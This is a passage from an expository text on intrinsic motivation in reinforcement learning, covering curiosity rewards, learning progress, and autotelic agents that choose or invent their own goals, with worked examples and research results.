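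Deci and Ryan's standard for autonomy is much weaker than Kant's. The heiress who sails because she loves it meets it fully, and so does the Mafioso, if his code fits with everything else he values. The standard concerns how a person relates to her own motives, and a motive can meet it without binding anyone else. It does show that a motive's outside origin is, on its own, a poor reason to deny that the motive is a person's own.

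### Flow and the word "autotelic"

The word "autotelic" came into engineering from the work of Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi, a Hungarian-American psychologist. In the 1960s he noticed that painters could work on a canvas for days without a break and then lose interest in it as soon as they finished. For *Beyond Boredom and Anxiety* (1975), he interviewed rock climbers, chess players, dancers, surgeons and others about why they put so much effort into what they did. He called an activity autotelic if people do it for its own sake, whatever else it may bring them. Many described being completely absorbed, forgetting themselves and losing track of time, a state he named flow.

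Flow depends on a balance between skill and challenge, along with clear goals and immediate feedback. A beginner at tennis may be absorbed in just getting the ball over the net. After some weeks this is too easy and she gets bored, so she needs a harder task to return to flow. If she then plays a much stronger opponent, she gets anxious and needs to improve her game. Because practice keeps raising her skill, she has to keep raising the challenge, so a person who seeks flow tends to keep learning. Csikszentmihalyi later added that skill and challenge must both be fairly high, because an easy task for someone with little skill produces only apathy.

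This appealed to engineers who wanted machines to keep learning without a teacher. In 2004, the roboticist Luc Steels proposed an "autotelic principle", on which a robot adjusts the difficulty of its own tasks to match its skill. But engineers came to use "autotelic" for agents that choose their own goals, whether or not they find them worthwhile, while in psychology an autotelic activity is one that a person finds worth doing for itself. Someone else can set the goal of such an activity. A climber can be in flow on a route that another person marked out, and Csikszentmihalyi and Judith LeFevre found in 1989 that people met the conditions for flow far more often at work, where an employer had presumably set most of the tasks, than in their free time.

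## Curiosity as a computed reward, from 1991

A reinforcement-learning agent learns only from numbers, so an engineer who wants a curious machine has to find a quantity that is high when there is something to learn. Berlyne had argued that a thing is surprising only relative to what someone already knows. A machine can make this comparison by continually predicting what it will sense next and checking each prediction against what happens.

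### Rewarding error, then rewarding its fall

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist working in Munich, built two rewards on this comparison. His system has a world model, which predicts what the agent will sense next, and a controller, which chooses the actions. In *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers* (1991), he rewarded the controller whenever the model's prediction differed from what the agent sensed. Because the model learns from its mistakes, its errors in a familiar situation usually shrink, and so does the reward. The controller then moves on to something the model predicts less well, and Schmidhuber called this boredom.

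He identified the flaw himself in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (1991). If part of the world is random, the model never learns to predict it, so the reward never runs out and the controller stays there. His remedy was to pay for improvement. An extra network estimates how large the world model's error will be in a given situation. After each step, both networks learn from what happened, and the curiosity reward is the drop in estimated error for that situation:

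$$r_{\text{int}} = \hat{e}_{\text{before}} - \hat{e}_{\text{after}}$$

The reward is positive if the predictions have become more reliable and negative if they have become less reliable. Later researchers call this quantity learning progress.

Suppose the agent in the room with the lever, the blocks and the screen of static spends some time on each. Its average prediction error, on a scale from 0 to 1, changes like this:

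| Activity | Error at first | Error later | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching the static | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Pulling the lever | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Moving the blocks | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

An agent rewarded for prediction error chooses the static, and prefers it more as it gets better at predicting the blocks. If the agent is instead rewarded for improving its predictions, it chooses the blocks until it stops improving, then turns to whatever it can still learn.

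The agent chooses the blocks only if the designer measures progress as a difference. If the designer measured it as a proportion, the agent would choose the lever, because its error there halved while its error on the blocks fell by only 37.5 per cent. The idea of curiosity does not determine which measure to use or how to compare errors of different kinds, so the designer must decide both. For example, an error of 0.1 about a block's position may not equal an error of 0.1 about the brightness of a screen.

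Schmidhuber tested the second reward in an artificial world of 100 states, which reacted to the agent partly at random and partly by fixed rules. The model's error on the fixed reactions fell up to ten times faster than with random exploration. Schmidhuber did not report a test against the first reward, so the results do not show how much the second improved on it.

### The robot dog's changing interests

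A robot that switches between activities can mistake the switch for learning. If the agent in the room goes from the blocks, where its error is 0.50, to the lever, where it is 0.05, its error drops by 0.45 although it has learned nothing. That is a larger drop than it achieved by practising with the blocks. Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, dealt with this by comparing errors only within the same kind of situation.

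Their robot starts with all its experiences in one region. When a region holds too many examples, the program splits it in two, choosing the split that leaves the outcomes in each part as similar as possible. Each region has its own predictor and its own list of past errors. Learning progress is the difference between two averages from that list:

$$LP = \bar{e}(t-\tau) - \bar{e}(t)$$

Each average covers about 25 errors, and the gap $\tau$ is typically 15 steps. Without averaging, a lucky guess about the static could look like learning. The robot usually chooses the action it expects to lead to the most progress, but sometimes acts at random.

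Oudeyer and colleagues put a Sony AIBO robot dog on a baby's play mat with one toy it could bite and another it could bash. The robot could turn its head, swing a leg and crouch to bite. Its three sensors registered whether a toy was in view, whether something was in its mouth and whether something was swinging in front of it. It had no information about which movements worked on which toy, or that it had to face a toy to detect it swinging.

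In the run they describe most fully, the dog began with random movements, then only looked around. Next it bit in all directions, then bashed without facing the toy. It went back to looking, this time around one of the toys, and then spent a period successfully biting the toy it could bite. Finally it concentrated on bashing the other one. Nobody had scheduled these stages or rewarded the dog for biting or bashing.

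A single run took nearly a day, so the researchers used recordings from the real robot to build a simulation and ran it 200 times. In 34 per cent of runs, the simulated dog progressed from looking to clumsy biting and bashing, and then to skilled biting and bashing. It reached a period of regular successful biting in every run and of successful bashing in 78 per cent. In some runs it started bashing before biting. Looking takes two numbers to specify, biting three and bashing four, so the simpler movements should be easier to learn, which partly explains the usual order.

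The dog is not autotelic in the sense Colas and colleagues prefer, because it predicts how much it will learn from an action but never represents a bitten toy as a goal. Oudeyer and colleagues describe the emergence of goals as one of the hardest open problems.

### The noisy television

Prediction error is simpler to compute than learning progress, and engineers continued to use it. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Yuri Burda, Harri Edwards and colleagues trained agents on prediction error alone in 54 environments, most of them Atari games. Many did well without ever receiving the score, probably because a player who survives longer sees more new scenes. The researchers then put a television in a virtual maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel. Each change showed an unpredictable picture, and the agent learned to reach the maze's goal much more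 slowly.

A robot that seeks prediction errors can also get stuck on events that aren't random. Oudeyer and colleagues describe a robot that keeps running into a wall because it cannot predict how it will bounce. The bounce obeys the laws of physics, but the robot knows too little about its own body and the wall to predict it. In a simulated test with sounds, their error-seeking robot wasted time on situations that taught it nothing useful. A progress-seeking robot mastered the interesting sounds about 2.6 times as fast as one that acted at random, although the random one led at first.

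Another remedy is to reward only changes that the agent can cause. Lintunen, Ady and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Formal Theory of the Need for Competence*, discuss a reward of this kind called RIDE:

$$r = \frac{\lVert \varphi(s') - \varphi(s) \rVert}{\sqrt{N(s')}}$$

Here $\varphi$ picks out the features of a state that the agent's actions affect, and $N(s')$ counts how often the agent has been in the new state. The agent is rewarded for moving a block but not for flickering static. For a change of the same size, the hundredth visit to a state earns a tenth of the reward that the first does. Giving the agent a remote control should weaken this defence, because the agent's actions then partly determine the picture, and almost every picture is new.

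Empowerment is an agent's ability to control its surroundings and to sense that control. Researchers measure it by how much information the agent's actions can carry about what it senses afterwards. The agent has more empowerment beside the blocks, which it can leave in many arrangements that it can tell apart, than in front of the static, which its actions do not affect.

### Searching for a reward that evolution might choose

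Schmidhuber and Oudeyer wrote their rewards by hand. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, instead asked which rewards a process like natural selection would favour. They separated the reward, from which an agent learns during its life, from fitness, which measures how well that life went. For each candidate reward function $r$, they let agents learn in a range of environments and averaged the fitness $F$ of the resulting life histories $h$. The best reward function is the one with the highest average:

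$$r^* = \arg\max_r \, \mathbb{E}[F(h)]$$

In one experiment, the agent lives on a grid of 36 squares with two boxes in randomly chosen corners. To eat, it must open a closed box and take the food on the very next step, before the food escapes. An open box has a one-in-ten chance of closing again at each step. Each meal adds one point of fitness. In the harder version, the agent lives for 20,000 steps, but the boxes contain no food for the first 10,000.

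Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 reward functions. The best one that rewarded only eating gave 0.5 after a meal and −0.01 otherwise. The best one overall gave 0.5 or 0.3 after a meal, depending on whether both boxes were open. It gave a hungry agent −0.05, but only −0.01 when a box was half open. This smaller penalty was enough to make the agent open boxes while they were still empty. By the time food arrived, the agent had already learned where the boxes were and how to open them, and it ate at a steady rate from then on. The agent rewarded only for eating still had to learn that opening boxes led to food. Other reward functions led agents to open the boxes even more often, but those agents spent too little time eating.

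To an observer, the agent would seem to be playing during the first half of such a life. Singh, Lewis and colleagues conclude in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, a longer account from 2010, that no sharp line separates intrinsic from extrinsic reward. Rewarded behaviours differ in how directly they lead to evolutionary success. Eating contributes at once, while opening an empty box helps only much later. In another experiment, drinking added nothing directly to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat, and the best reward functions penalized thirst.

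They also deny that coming from inside makes intrinsic rewards special. All of an animal's reward signals, including those from food, arise within its body, as Oudeyer and Kaplan also emphasize in *What is Intrinsic Motivation?* (2007). Kant's turnspit is a related example, since its movements have an inner source too.

The conclusion holds for learning algorithms, which treat both kinds of reward as numbers to maximize. It does less to undermine the psychologists' distinction, which concerns why a person acts. A teenager may visit her grandfather for the card games or for her allowance, and knowing how much the visit contributes to survival or reproduction does not tell us which.

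### Competence, autonomy and relatedness

Of the three needs in self-determination theory, competence has the clearest counterparts in machines. The difficulty is that psychologists use the word for several things. Deterding, Guckelsberger and colleagues (2026) examined the theory's main texts and found at least three meanings. Lintunen and colleagues, who are the same four researchers, had worked from an earlier list of four and matched each meaning to reward formulas. These are the three that remain:

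| Meaning of competence | Example in the room | A reward that resembles it |
|---|---|---|
| Effectance, or seeing that one's action has consequences, even unintended ones | The agent knocks a block and sees it slide | RIDE |
| Task performance, or doing well at something one intended | The agent builds the tower it set out to build | A reward for getting close to a goal |
| Capacity growth, or gaining stronger or more varied skills | The agent's towers fall less often than they used to | Learning progress |

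The fourth meaning was skill use, or noticing that one is exercising an ability. Lintunen and colleagues match it to rewards that include one for behavior that makes clear which skill the agent is using.

An activity can fit one of these meanings but not another. An adult who stacks two blocks performs the task well but gains no new capacity. According to self-determination theory, people seek challenges suited to their abilities, so stacking two blocks should give her little satisfaction. Deterding and colleagues show that this claim is coherent only under some meanings of competence. They also examined three common questionnaires for measuring competence and found that only one of the sixteen statements concerns learning new skills. Learning progress therefore matches a part of competence that psychologists emphasize in their definitions but rarely measure.

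None of the formulas for prediction error, learning progress or empowerment has a term for autonomy. Deterding and colleagues deliberately set autonomy aside, and Lintunen and colleagues formalize only competence. Empowerment measures control over the surroundings, which a person can have without autonomy. A crane driver controls a great deal even if her employer dictates every lift, but her autonomy, in Deci and Ryan's sense, depends on whether she endorses what she is doing.

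Relatedness is missing too. Oudeyer and colleagues speculate that a drive for learning progress could explain why infants between two and four months become interested in people. Parents imitate their babies and take turns with them, which makes them easier to predict. But an infant with only this drive would not care about her parents. She would attend to them for what she could learn from predicting them, and would lose interest once she could predict them well.

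### Could payment spoil a machine's curiosity?

People in Deci's experiments lost interest in an activity after being paid for it. An agent that maximizes a simple sum of rewards has no obvious reason to do the same. Schmidhuber adds any external reward to the curiosity reward, and Oudeyer and colleagues suggest a weighted sum. Suppose the agent in the room gets a reward of 0.3 for learning progress with the blocks, and an engineer gives it another 1 for each tower. The total with one tower is 1.3, and when the engineer stops adding rewards, the agent is still rewarded for whatever learning progress remains.

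The agent's behaviour may take time to adjust after the added reward for building towers stops. Many agents, including those of Schmidhuber and Singh, use Q-learning, which estimates how much future reward each action will bring and updates the estimate a little after every step. The estimate for building towers therefore starts too high and comes down gradually, so for a while the agent may build more towers than one that never received the added reward. Deci found the opposite in people. Those who had been paid for an activity did less of it after the payments stopped than those who had never been paid.

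External rewards could reduce the agent's interest indirectly, by making it practise more and so leaving it less to learn when the rewards end. An experimenter might mistake this for the human effect, but an agent that practised as much without external rewards would lose interest too. Practice does not explain the nursery-school results as easily, because the children who got the certificate as a surprise had also drawn pictures.

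An engineer could reproduce Deci's result by making the weight on curiosity fall whenever somebody pays the agent, but this would write the result into the program. An agent might also learn to avoid the blocks if payment for them had often come before tedious work, but this would be an ordinary learned association and would not require the agent to feel controlled. A test of Deci's own explanation would need a machine that represents why it is acting and has a motive that external control could frustrate.

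### Curiosity rewards in 2025 and 2026

Early work on artificial curiosity tried to model how children learn, but Lintunen and colleagues note that much recent work does not share this aim. They call for more experiments that compare different intrinsic rewards with one another and with human behaviour.

Curiosity can serve an assigned task in the training of language models. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024), by Zhang-Wei Hong and colleagues, describes a model trained to find prompts that make another model give harmful answers. It earns extra reward for prompts unlike those it has already tried, which discourages it from repeating one successful attack. Runpeng Dai, Linfeng Song and colleagues (2025) use curiosity to train models to reason. Their method, called CDE, rewards correct answers and adds a bonus when the model assigned its own answer a low probability,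 or when several estimates of how well it will do differ. They report a gain of about three points on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. The first bonus resembles Schmidhuber's original reward for surprise, except that the surprise concerns the model's own text.

In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis explicitly propose choosing internal rewards for an agent that "optimize the designer's goals". In all these systems, the designer still supplies the drive or the standard for selecting it, chooses the measure of error or novelty, and determines what the agent can sense and do.

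## Choosing goals from a given space, from 2004

The curiosity rewards that Schmidhuber and Oudeyer designed depend on prediction and don't give an agent a goal. Under Steels's autotelic principle of 2004, a robot instead matches the difficulty of its own tasks to its skill. In the room with the lever and the blocks, an agent that reliably stacked two blocks would try three. If the three-block towers kept falling, it would go back to two.

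An engineer has to supply the scale of difficulty, here the number of blocks. The principle also assumes that an agent can improve at whatever it finds moderately hard. Suppose the agent's goal is for the screen of static to be darker than average the next time it looks. It succeeds half the time, which looks like a well-matched challenge, but practice will not help. One remedy is to measure whether the agent's success rate is changing, which extends the idea of learning progress to goals as well as predictions.

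### Aiming at places instead of trying movements

A robot can learn to use its arm by making random movements and recording where its hand ends up, which roboticists call motor babbling. In goal babbling, the robot picks a position for its hand and tries to reach it. The difference matters for an arm with many joints, because many different movements put the hand in the same place. Baranes and Oudeyer (2013) point out in *Active Learning of Inverse Models with Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration in Robots* that a robot exploring movements may find ten ways to push a ball forward when it could have learned to push it in ten directions. Their main example is a simulated arm with 15 joints. Describing its posture and next movement takes 30 numbers, while describing the position of its hand takes two.

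Their program picks a point as the goal and moves the hand towards it in small steps, using its records of earlier movements to work out how to turn the joints. If the hand does not move as expected, the robot makes a batch of small random movements to learn how the arm behaves in that posture. After each attempt, the program gives the robot a score for competence, where $D$ is a distance:

$$C = -\frac{D(\text{goal}, \text{final position})}{D(\text{start}, \text{goal})}$$

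A hand that starts 20 units from the goal and finishes 5 units away scores −0.25. An attempt that reaches the goal exactly scores 0, and one that ends further away than it began scores −1.

The program divides the space of goals into regions, much as the robot dog's program divided its experiences. In each region, it compares the newer half of the recent scores with the older half. About 70 per cent of the time, the robot picks a region at random, favouring those where the scores changed more, and aims at a random point inside it. Another 20 per cent of the time, it aims at a random point anywhere in the space, and otherwise it aims near a goal it did badly on.

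Baranes and Oudeyer compared this method with three others. One made random movements, one chose movements that improved the robot's predictions, and one picked goals at random. They ran each method 15 times for 200,000 small steps, in a goal space more than nine times as large as the area the arm could reach. They then measured how far the hand ended up from each of 100 reachable positions. With 15 joints, both methods that used goals ended with smaller errors than both methods that explored movements. Choosing goals by progress had the smallest errors, by a margin that chance would rarely produce (*p* = 0.002).

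Choosing goals does not always work better than moving at random. With a 7-joint arm, random movements did better than random goals for most of the run, because most of the random goals were out of reach. Choosing goals by progress still did best with this arm, but in a separate test it did worse than random movements when the goal space was 400 or 900 times as large as the reachable area. Baranes and Oudeyer conclude that a person still has to set at least rough limits on the goal space.

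In one run, the robot spent an early period aiming almost entirely at places it could not reach. Some regions contained a small reachable corner, which gave them good scores at first. As the robot tried the rest of such a region, the region's average score fell. The program treats a fall in competence, like a rise, as a reason to practise in a region, because a fall may mean that part of the body has broken and the robot needs to practise again. Here the robot had no lost skill to recover, but its attempts did help the program separate reachable places from unreachable ones.

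### The training loop

Baranes and Oudeyer's robot searched its stored movements for useful ones. Most later autotelic agents train a neural network by reinforcement learning, and the survey by Colas and colleagues sets out the loop they share. If the agent in the room can choose target positions for a block, one round goes like this:

1. The agent observes where its arm and the blocks are.
2. The goal generator samples a goal, such as moving block A 30 cm to the right.
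3. The agent follows its policy for that goal for a fixed time, say 50 steps.
4. The agent stores each step in its memory, along with the goal it was pursuing.
5. The agent draws a batch of steps from memory and relabels some of them with goals that it did achieve.
6. The agent computes a reward for each step by applying the success test for the goal that the step now carries.
7. The agent uses these rewards to update its policy, and uses its record of successes and failures to update the way it samples goals.

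More advanced agents also update their goal representations and success tests at the end of each round.

The relabelling, known as hindsight, matters most early on, when the agent almost never succeeds. Suppose the agent tries to push block A to the right but knocks it 12 cm to the left. If the success test gives a reward of 0 for success and −1 otherwise, all 50 steps get −1, and the rewards don't distinguish the useful steps from the rest. The agent relabels the steps as an attempt to move the block 12 cm to the left. The last step now gets 0, and the learning algorithm can work back from it to the movements that led there. *Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration Processes with Automatic Curriculum Learning* (2017) uses a similar example, in which a learner fails to push an object to the right but learns how to push it to the left.

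The relabelled record is good evidence because the goal influences only which actions the agent chooses. Once the gripper hits the block, the block slides the same way whatever the agent was trying to do. The method needs a learning algorithm that can learn from actions chosen for another purpose. It also cannot help with outcomes that never occur, so an agent that has never lifted a block has no steps to relabel as building a tower.

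Hindsight also requires the agent to apply the success test to any goal, including goals it was not pursuing at the time. The agent therefore needs access to the reward function itself, unlike an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent. The designer usually provides this function.

The agent learns from relabelled goals exactly as it learns from goals it selected, even though relabelling a goal is not the same as choosing one. Similarly, a person who aims at one target, hits another and claims to have meant it has not set herself a new goal. In this loop, choosing a goal affects what experience the agent collects, but the agent can also become skilled at reaching goals it never chose.

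### Choosing the next goal

Colas, Fournier and colleagues (2018), in *CURIOUS*, give a simple formula for choosing among $N$ kinds of goal. The learning progress $LP_i$ on a kind of goal is the change in the agent's success rate between an earlier set of attempts and a recent one. The probability of choosing it is

$$p_i = \frac{\varepsilon}{N} + (1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{|LP_i|}{\sum_j |LP_j|}$$

The agent spends a fraction $\varepsilon$ of its choices evenly across all the goals and divides the rest in proportion to progress. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and three goals, the agent in the room might choose as follows:

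| Goal | Earlier success | Recent success | Progress | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack two blocks | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 84% |
| Lift one block | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.01 | 9% |
| Stack five blocks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7% |

The total progress is 0.31, and "stack two" accounts for 0.30 of it. Its share of practice is therefore 0.8 × 0.30/0.31, or about 77 per cent, plus a third of the remaining 20 per cent, which makes about 84 per cent in all. The agent spends most of its time on what it is getting better at, and little on what it already does well or cannot do at all.

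The agent needs the 7 per cent that goes to "stack five" to find out when that goal has come within reach. The absolute value in the formula similarly brings the agent back to goals it has become worse at. If its success at lifting a block dropped from 0.96 to 0.66, lifting would count for as much as stacking two, and the agent would go back to practising it.

The agent has to estimate its success rates, and estimates from small samples can be unreliable. Suppose the goal is to see a dark screen, which happens half the time whatever the agent does. If the agent compares its last ten attempts with the ten before, the two success rates will typically differ by about 0.2 by chance, and the formula will count this difference as progress. With a hundred attempts in each set, the typical difference is only 0.07, but the agent takes longer to notice real changes. Measuring progress therefore makes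 the agent less likely to get stuck on unlearnable goals, but doesn't eliminate the problem.

The CURIOUS agent is a simulated robot arm with two cubes on a table in front of it. It has four kinds of goal: moving its gripper to a point, pushing a cube to a point on the table, placing a cube at a point in space, and stacking one cube on the other. Each kind has its own range of targets and success test. The agent uses the formula to choose a kind of goal, then picks a target at random. It spends about a tenth of its rounds testing itself, without the random variation it normally adds to its movements.

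The same probabilities determine what the agent learns from its memory. If pushing has a probability of 60 per cent, 60 per cent of each training batch comes from rounds in which the cube moved. The agent treats those steps as attempts at pushing, even if it was trying to do something else. It usually also replaces the target with a position that the cube reached later in the same round.

In the run that Colas and colleagues describe, the arm learned to control its gripper, then to push a cube, then to place it and finally to stack it. Many other ways of choosing goals might lead to much the same order, because an arm cannot place a cube without first getting its gripper to it. Around episode 80,000, the agent's success at placing the cube fell for no obvious reason. Its measure of progress counts falls as well as gains, so measured progress went up and the agent practised placing the cube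 more often.

Comparisons with an otherwise identical agent that chose goals at random are better evidence. In one experiment, the agents trained on a slightly different set of goals and then began to see one cube in the wrong place. Their average success fell by about a quarter. Agents that chose by progress regained 95 per cent of their earlier performance in 43,000 episodes, while those that chose at random took 78,000. In another experiment, the researchers added four or seven kinds of impossible goal, which involved moving cubes that were out of the arm's reach. With seven impossible kinds and four possible ones, an agent that chooses at random wastes nearly two-thirds of its rounds. The advantage of choosing by progress grew with the number of impossible kinds.

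These experiments show that the formula saves practice time, especially when many of the goals are impossible. The researchers defined every kind of goal by hand, so the experiments do not test whether an agent could do without those categories.

### Too many goals to track

CURIOUS can test itself regularly because it has only a few kinds of goal. An agent whose goals are sentences may have thousands, too many to practise each one often enough to measure its progress. One solution is for an expert to group similar goals so that the agent can track its progress on each group. But a group may contain both easy and hard goals, and practice in one group may improve performance in another.

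Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, have the agent learn to predict its own success rate instead. The text of a goal goes through a language model, and a small network turns the result into an estimated probability of success. Training adjusts both parts to fit the successes and failures of recent attempts. Since the language model represents similar goals in similar ways, growing one plant can raise the agent's estimate for other plants it has not tried. The program also keeps older versions of the estimator. Its measure of progress on a goal $g$ is the difference between what the current version and an older one predict:

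$$|LP(g)| = |C_{\text{now}}(g) - C_{\text{before}}(g)|$$

The agent can therefore estimate its progress on a goal that it has never attempted.

The test took place in Little-Zoo, a text-only simulated world. The agent can pick things up, grow plants with water, and use plants to raise herbivores and herbivores to raise carnivores. Each goal combines an instruction with a set of available objects, and many combinations are impossible. For example, the agent cannot grow a lion without water, because the food chain begins with plants, which need water. Of the 25,000 goals in the main experiment, 80 per cent were impossible and only 0.1 per cent, or about 25, involved growing a carnivore.

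After 500,000 episodes, the agent using MAGELLAN succeeded at least 90 per cent of the time in all four categories of possible goals. Two other methods also worked without groups defined by experts, one choosing goals at random and the other measuring progress separately on each goal, but neither reached this level. An agent that was given expert groups learned faster than MAGELLAN, largely because the experts had put all the impossible goals in one group. When that agent explored at random, it chose among five groups and so picked an impossible goal about one time in five, whereas MAGELLAN picked one four times in five.

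Gaven and colleagues also tested the predictions on goals the agent had not practised. MAGELLAN's success-rate estimates were off by 0.11 on average, close to the 0.09 of the method with expert groups. The method that tracked each goal separately was off by 0.53, because it predicted zero success for every new goal. MAGELLAN did worst on carnivore goals, with an average error of 0.30.

Gaven and colleagues used a small language model (248 million parameters) and advise against generalizing their results to real-world settings. Their method reduces the designer's work in one respect, because the agent learns for itself which goals resemble one another. The researchers still provided the list of goals and a function that checked whether the agent had achieved each one.

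### Progress without success

People also have to choose goals before they have much evidence of success. Someone trying to open a combination lock fails every time until the last attempt, so her success rate shows no progress, even though each new combination she tries rules out one possibility. In *Latent Learning Progress Drives Autonomous Goal Selection in Human Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Molinaro, Colas and colleagues call this kind of progress latent learning progress and test whether it guides people's choices.

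They had 175 university students play an online game about alchemy. In each of 144 rounds, a player chose one of six potions, added ingredients in some order and found out whether the recipe was right. The researchers measured how much of the search remained:

$$L = 1 - \frac{\text{recipes tried}}{\text{possible recipes}}$$

A two-ingredient potion has 12 possible recipes. After the player tries six different wrong recipes, $L$ has fallen from 1 to 0.5, although the player's success rate is still 0. Once the player finds the right recipe, $L$ drops to 0.

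The researchers compared five statistical models of the players' choices, all of which accounted for how often a player had succeeded with each potion. The model that added latent progress explained the choices best, with a weight of 0.63 out of 1. A model that combined latent progress with a preference about potions whose recipes were related had a weight of 0.22, and the model that added ordinary learning progress had a weight of 0.12. Most players favoured potions they had not yet mastered but were close to solving.

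The game suited latent progress because each potion had one correct recipe and every new failure was informative. Ordinary progress may matter more in tasks without these features, and Molinaro and colleagues cite two earlier experiments in which it helped explain people's choices. Their measure of latent progress also tracks how close a player is to the answer, so the result could partly reflect a wish to finish what one has nearly solved. Many players stuck with one potion until they had worked it out. When the researchers added a simple tendency to repeat the last choice to their models, the conclusion did not change.

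MAGELLAN does not reason this way. It learns only from successes and failures, so a hundred informative failures to open a lock would still leave its estimated chance of success near zero. Molinaro and colleagues suggest building a sense of latent progress into machines, so that they could detect improvement before their first success.

Molinaro and colleagues' formula summarizes choices that people had already made, and a few players moved between potions with no apparent plan. In CURIOUS, the formula is the program that makes the choice, so the agent cannot depart from it. But the players, like the machines, were choosing from a list of goals that somebody else had written.

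### Judging an agent by goals it may not have

Engineers usually judge a reinforcement-learning agent by its score on the task they gave it, but an autotelic agent may have spent its time on something else. An agent that has practised sorting blocks by colour will look incompetent on a test of tower-building. In their survey, Colas and colleagues suggest that people should ideally interact with a trained agent, find out what it is good at and test how far those abilities go. This is slow and subjective, so they also list measures that make agents easier to compare.

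Researchers can measure how much of its surroundings an agent has explored, or count the interesting things it has learned to do, though the experimenter decides what is interesting. They can keep some goals out of training and test the agent on them afterwards. They can also give the agent a new task and see whether it learns faster than an agent trained only on that task. Colas and colleagues warn against treating faster learning on a new task as the purpose of the earlier exploration, since people's play does not aim at any particular future task either.

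Researchers can also test how the agent learns. They can examine its internal representations or plot the goals it chose over time, which is how Baranes and Oudeyer discovered that their robot chose unreachable places as goals early on. They can also add objects the agent cannot control or change the environment during training, as in the experiments with CURIOUS.

Most of these methods depend on somebody's view of which goals matter. Gaven and colleagues, for example, averaged MAGELLAN's success over the four categories of possible goals, so growing carnivores counted for a quarter of the score although it made up only 0.1 per cent of the goals. An agent that mastered everything except carnivores could score at most 75 per cent. This weighting is a reasonable way to test whether an agent can learn rare and difficult skills, but it reflects the experimenters' priorities. Evaluation will be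 harder for agents that invent goals nobody has listed. The systems described here can estimate their own competence and decide what to practise next, but their designers usually supply the goal space, the success test and the drive.

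## Inventing goals outside the given space, from 2011

An agent that chooses among goals supplied by someone else decides only the order in which it pursues them. The MAGELLAN agent learned which of its 25,000 goals were worth practising, but Gaven and colleagues had supplied all of them. Colas and colleagues make this criticism of most of the systems they survey, including one whose goals are logical combinations of conditions such as holding, seeing or being near an object. The number of combinations is huge, but engineers wrote both the conditions and the rules for combining them.

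Researchers have tried several ways to go beyond a given space of goals. Some let the agent learn what its goals can be about. Others generate new problems together with agents that solve them, or have a computer write goals as programs.

### Learning the goal space from experience

A robot with a camera could use an image as its goal and try to make the scene match it. But it cannot generate goal images by choosing pixels at random, because nearly all of them would be static. Comparing pixels is also a poor way to measure success. If a 5 cm block is 6 cm from its target, the two images of the block do not overlap, so the pixels differ about as much as if the block were 60 cm away.

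Nair, Pong and colleagues (2018), in *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals*, deal with both problems using one neural network, a variational autoencoder. The network compresses each image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the image from the list. Training also keeps the lists close to a simple bell-shaped distribution, so a list drawn from that distribution usually stands for a plausible scene. In their method, RIG, the robot first moves at random and trains the network on what it sees. It then draws a list $z_g$ as its goal, acts, and receives the reward

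$$r = -\lVert z - z_g \rVert$$

where $z$ is the compressed version of the current image. As the robot collects new images, it continues to train the network on them. One learned model therefore supplies the goals, their representation and the measure of distance to them, and nobody has to specify that goals concern the positions of blocks.

RIG's imagined goals resemble what the robot has already seen. Colas and colleagues say that such agents can choose only within the "convex hull" of their past goals, the region between them, and contrast this with recombining sentences to describe things that have never happened. *Imagination* may be too strong a word for what RIG does. *Physically-Grounded Goal Imagination* (2025) adds that RIG assumes the robot can reach every imagined goal from wherever it starts. For example, a robot that has knocked a block off the table can still imagine the block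 on the table, even if its arm can't reach the floor.

A robot that has mostly seen a closed door will also mostly set itself the goal of a closed door. Skew-Fit, which Pong, Dalal and colleagues (2019), in *Skew-Fit*, built on top of RIG, corrects this by giving rare images more weight when it trains the goal generator. If $q(s)$ is the probability that the current generator gives to an image $s$, the weight is

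$$w(s) = q(s)^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha < 0$$

Suppose 90 of 100 stored images show the door closed and 10 show it open, and the generator has learned these proportions. Without the weights, a tenth of the new goals show an open door. With $\alpha = -0.5$ a quarter do, and with $\alpha = -1$ half do. The robot then practises opening the door, sees it open more often and can go on to angles it has seen less often. Pong and colleagues prove that under certain conditions the goals end up evenly spread over all valid states, even if nobody knows beforehand which states those are.

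The researchers tested Skew-Fit on a real robot arm in front of a door, with no reward for opening it. Every seven and a half minutes, they gave the robot five goal images and judged by eye whether it had reached them. With RIG alone, the robot began to open the door only after five hours. With Skew-Fit, it sometimes succeeded after three hours and nearly always after five and a half. They trained only one agent with each method, but Skew-Fit also did better in simulated tasks that they repeated six times.

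Even coverage is a doubtful aim when the room contains a screen showing static, because almost every image of the screen is rare. An agent that favoured rare images would keep setting itself goals it could not achieve. Colas and colleagues mention a later method that directs goals towards parts of the scene the agent can control.

Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, use no goal images at all. At the start of each round, their agent, DIAYN, receives a number, say from 1 to 6, and acts under that number until the round ends. At first the numbers mean nothing. A classifier learns to tell from the states the agent visits which number it has, and the agent's reward in state $s$ under number $z$ is

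$$r = \log q(z \mid s) - \log p(z)$$

Here $q$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct number, and $p$ is the chance of drawing that number. With six equally likely numbers, the reward is about 1.7 when $q$ is 0.9 and 0 when $q$ is 1/6, which is no better than chance. The agent therefore learns to behave in recognisably different ways. It could do this just by holding its arm at six slightly different heights, so the method also rewards it for acting as randomly as possible under each number. Random movements would blur such small differences, which pushes the six behaviours further apart.

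In a simple test, six skills spread out across an empty square. A simulated runner called the half cheetah learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds, do flips and fall over. A four-legged body learned to jump and to walk in many curves, though never in a straight line. In some standard tests, one of the skills solved the task even though the agent had never received the task's reward.

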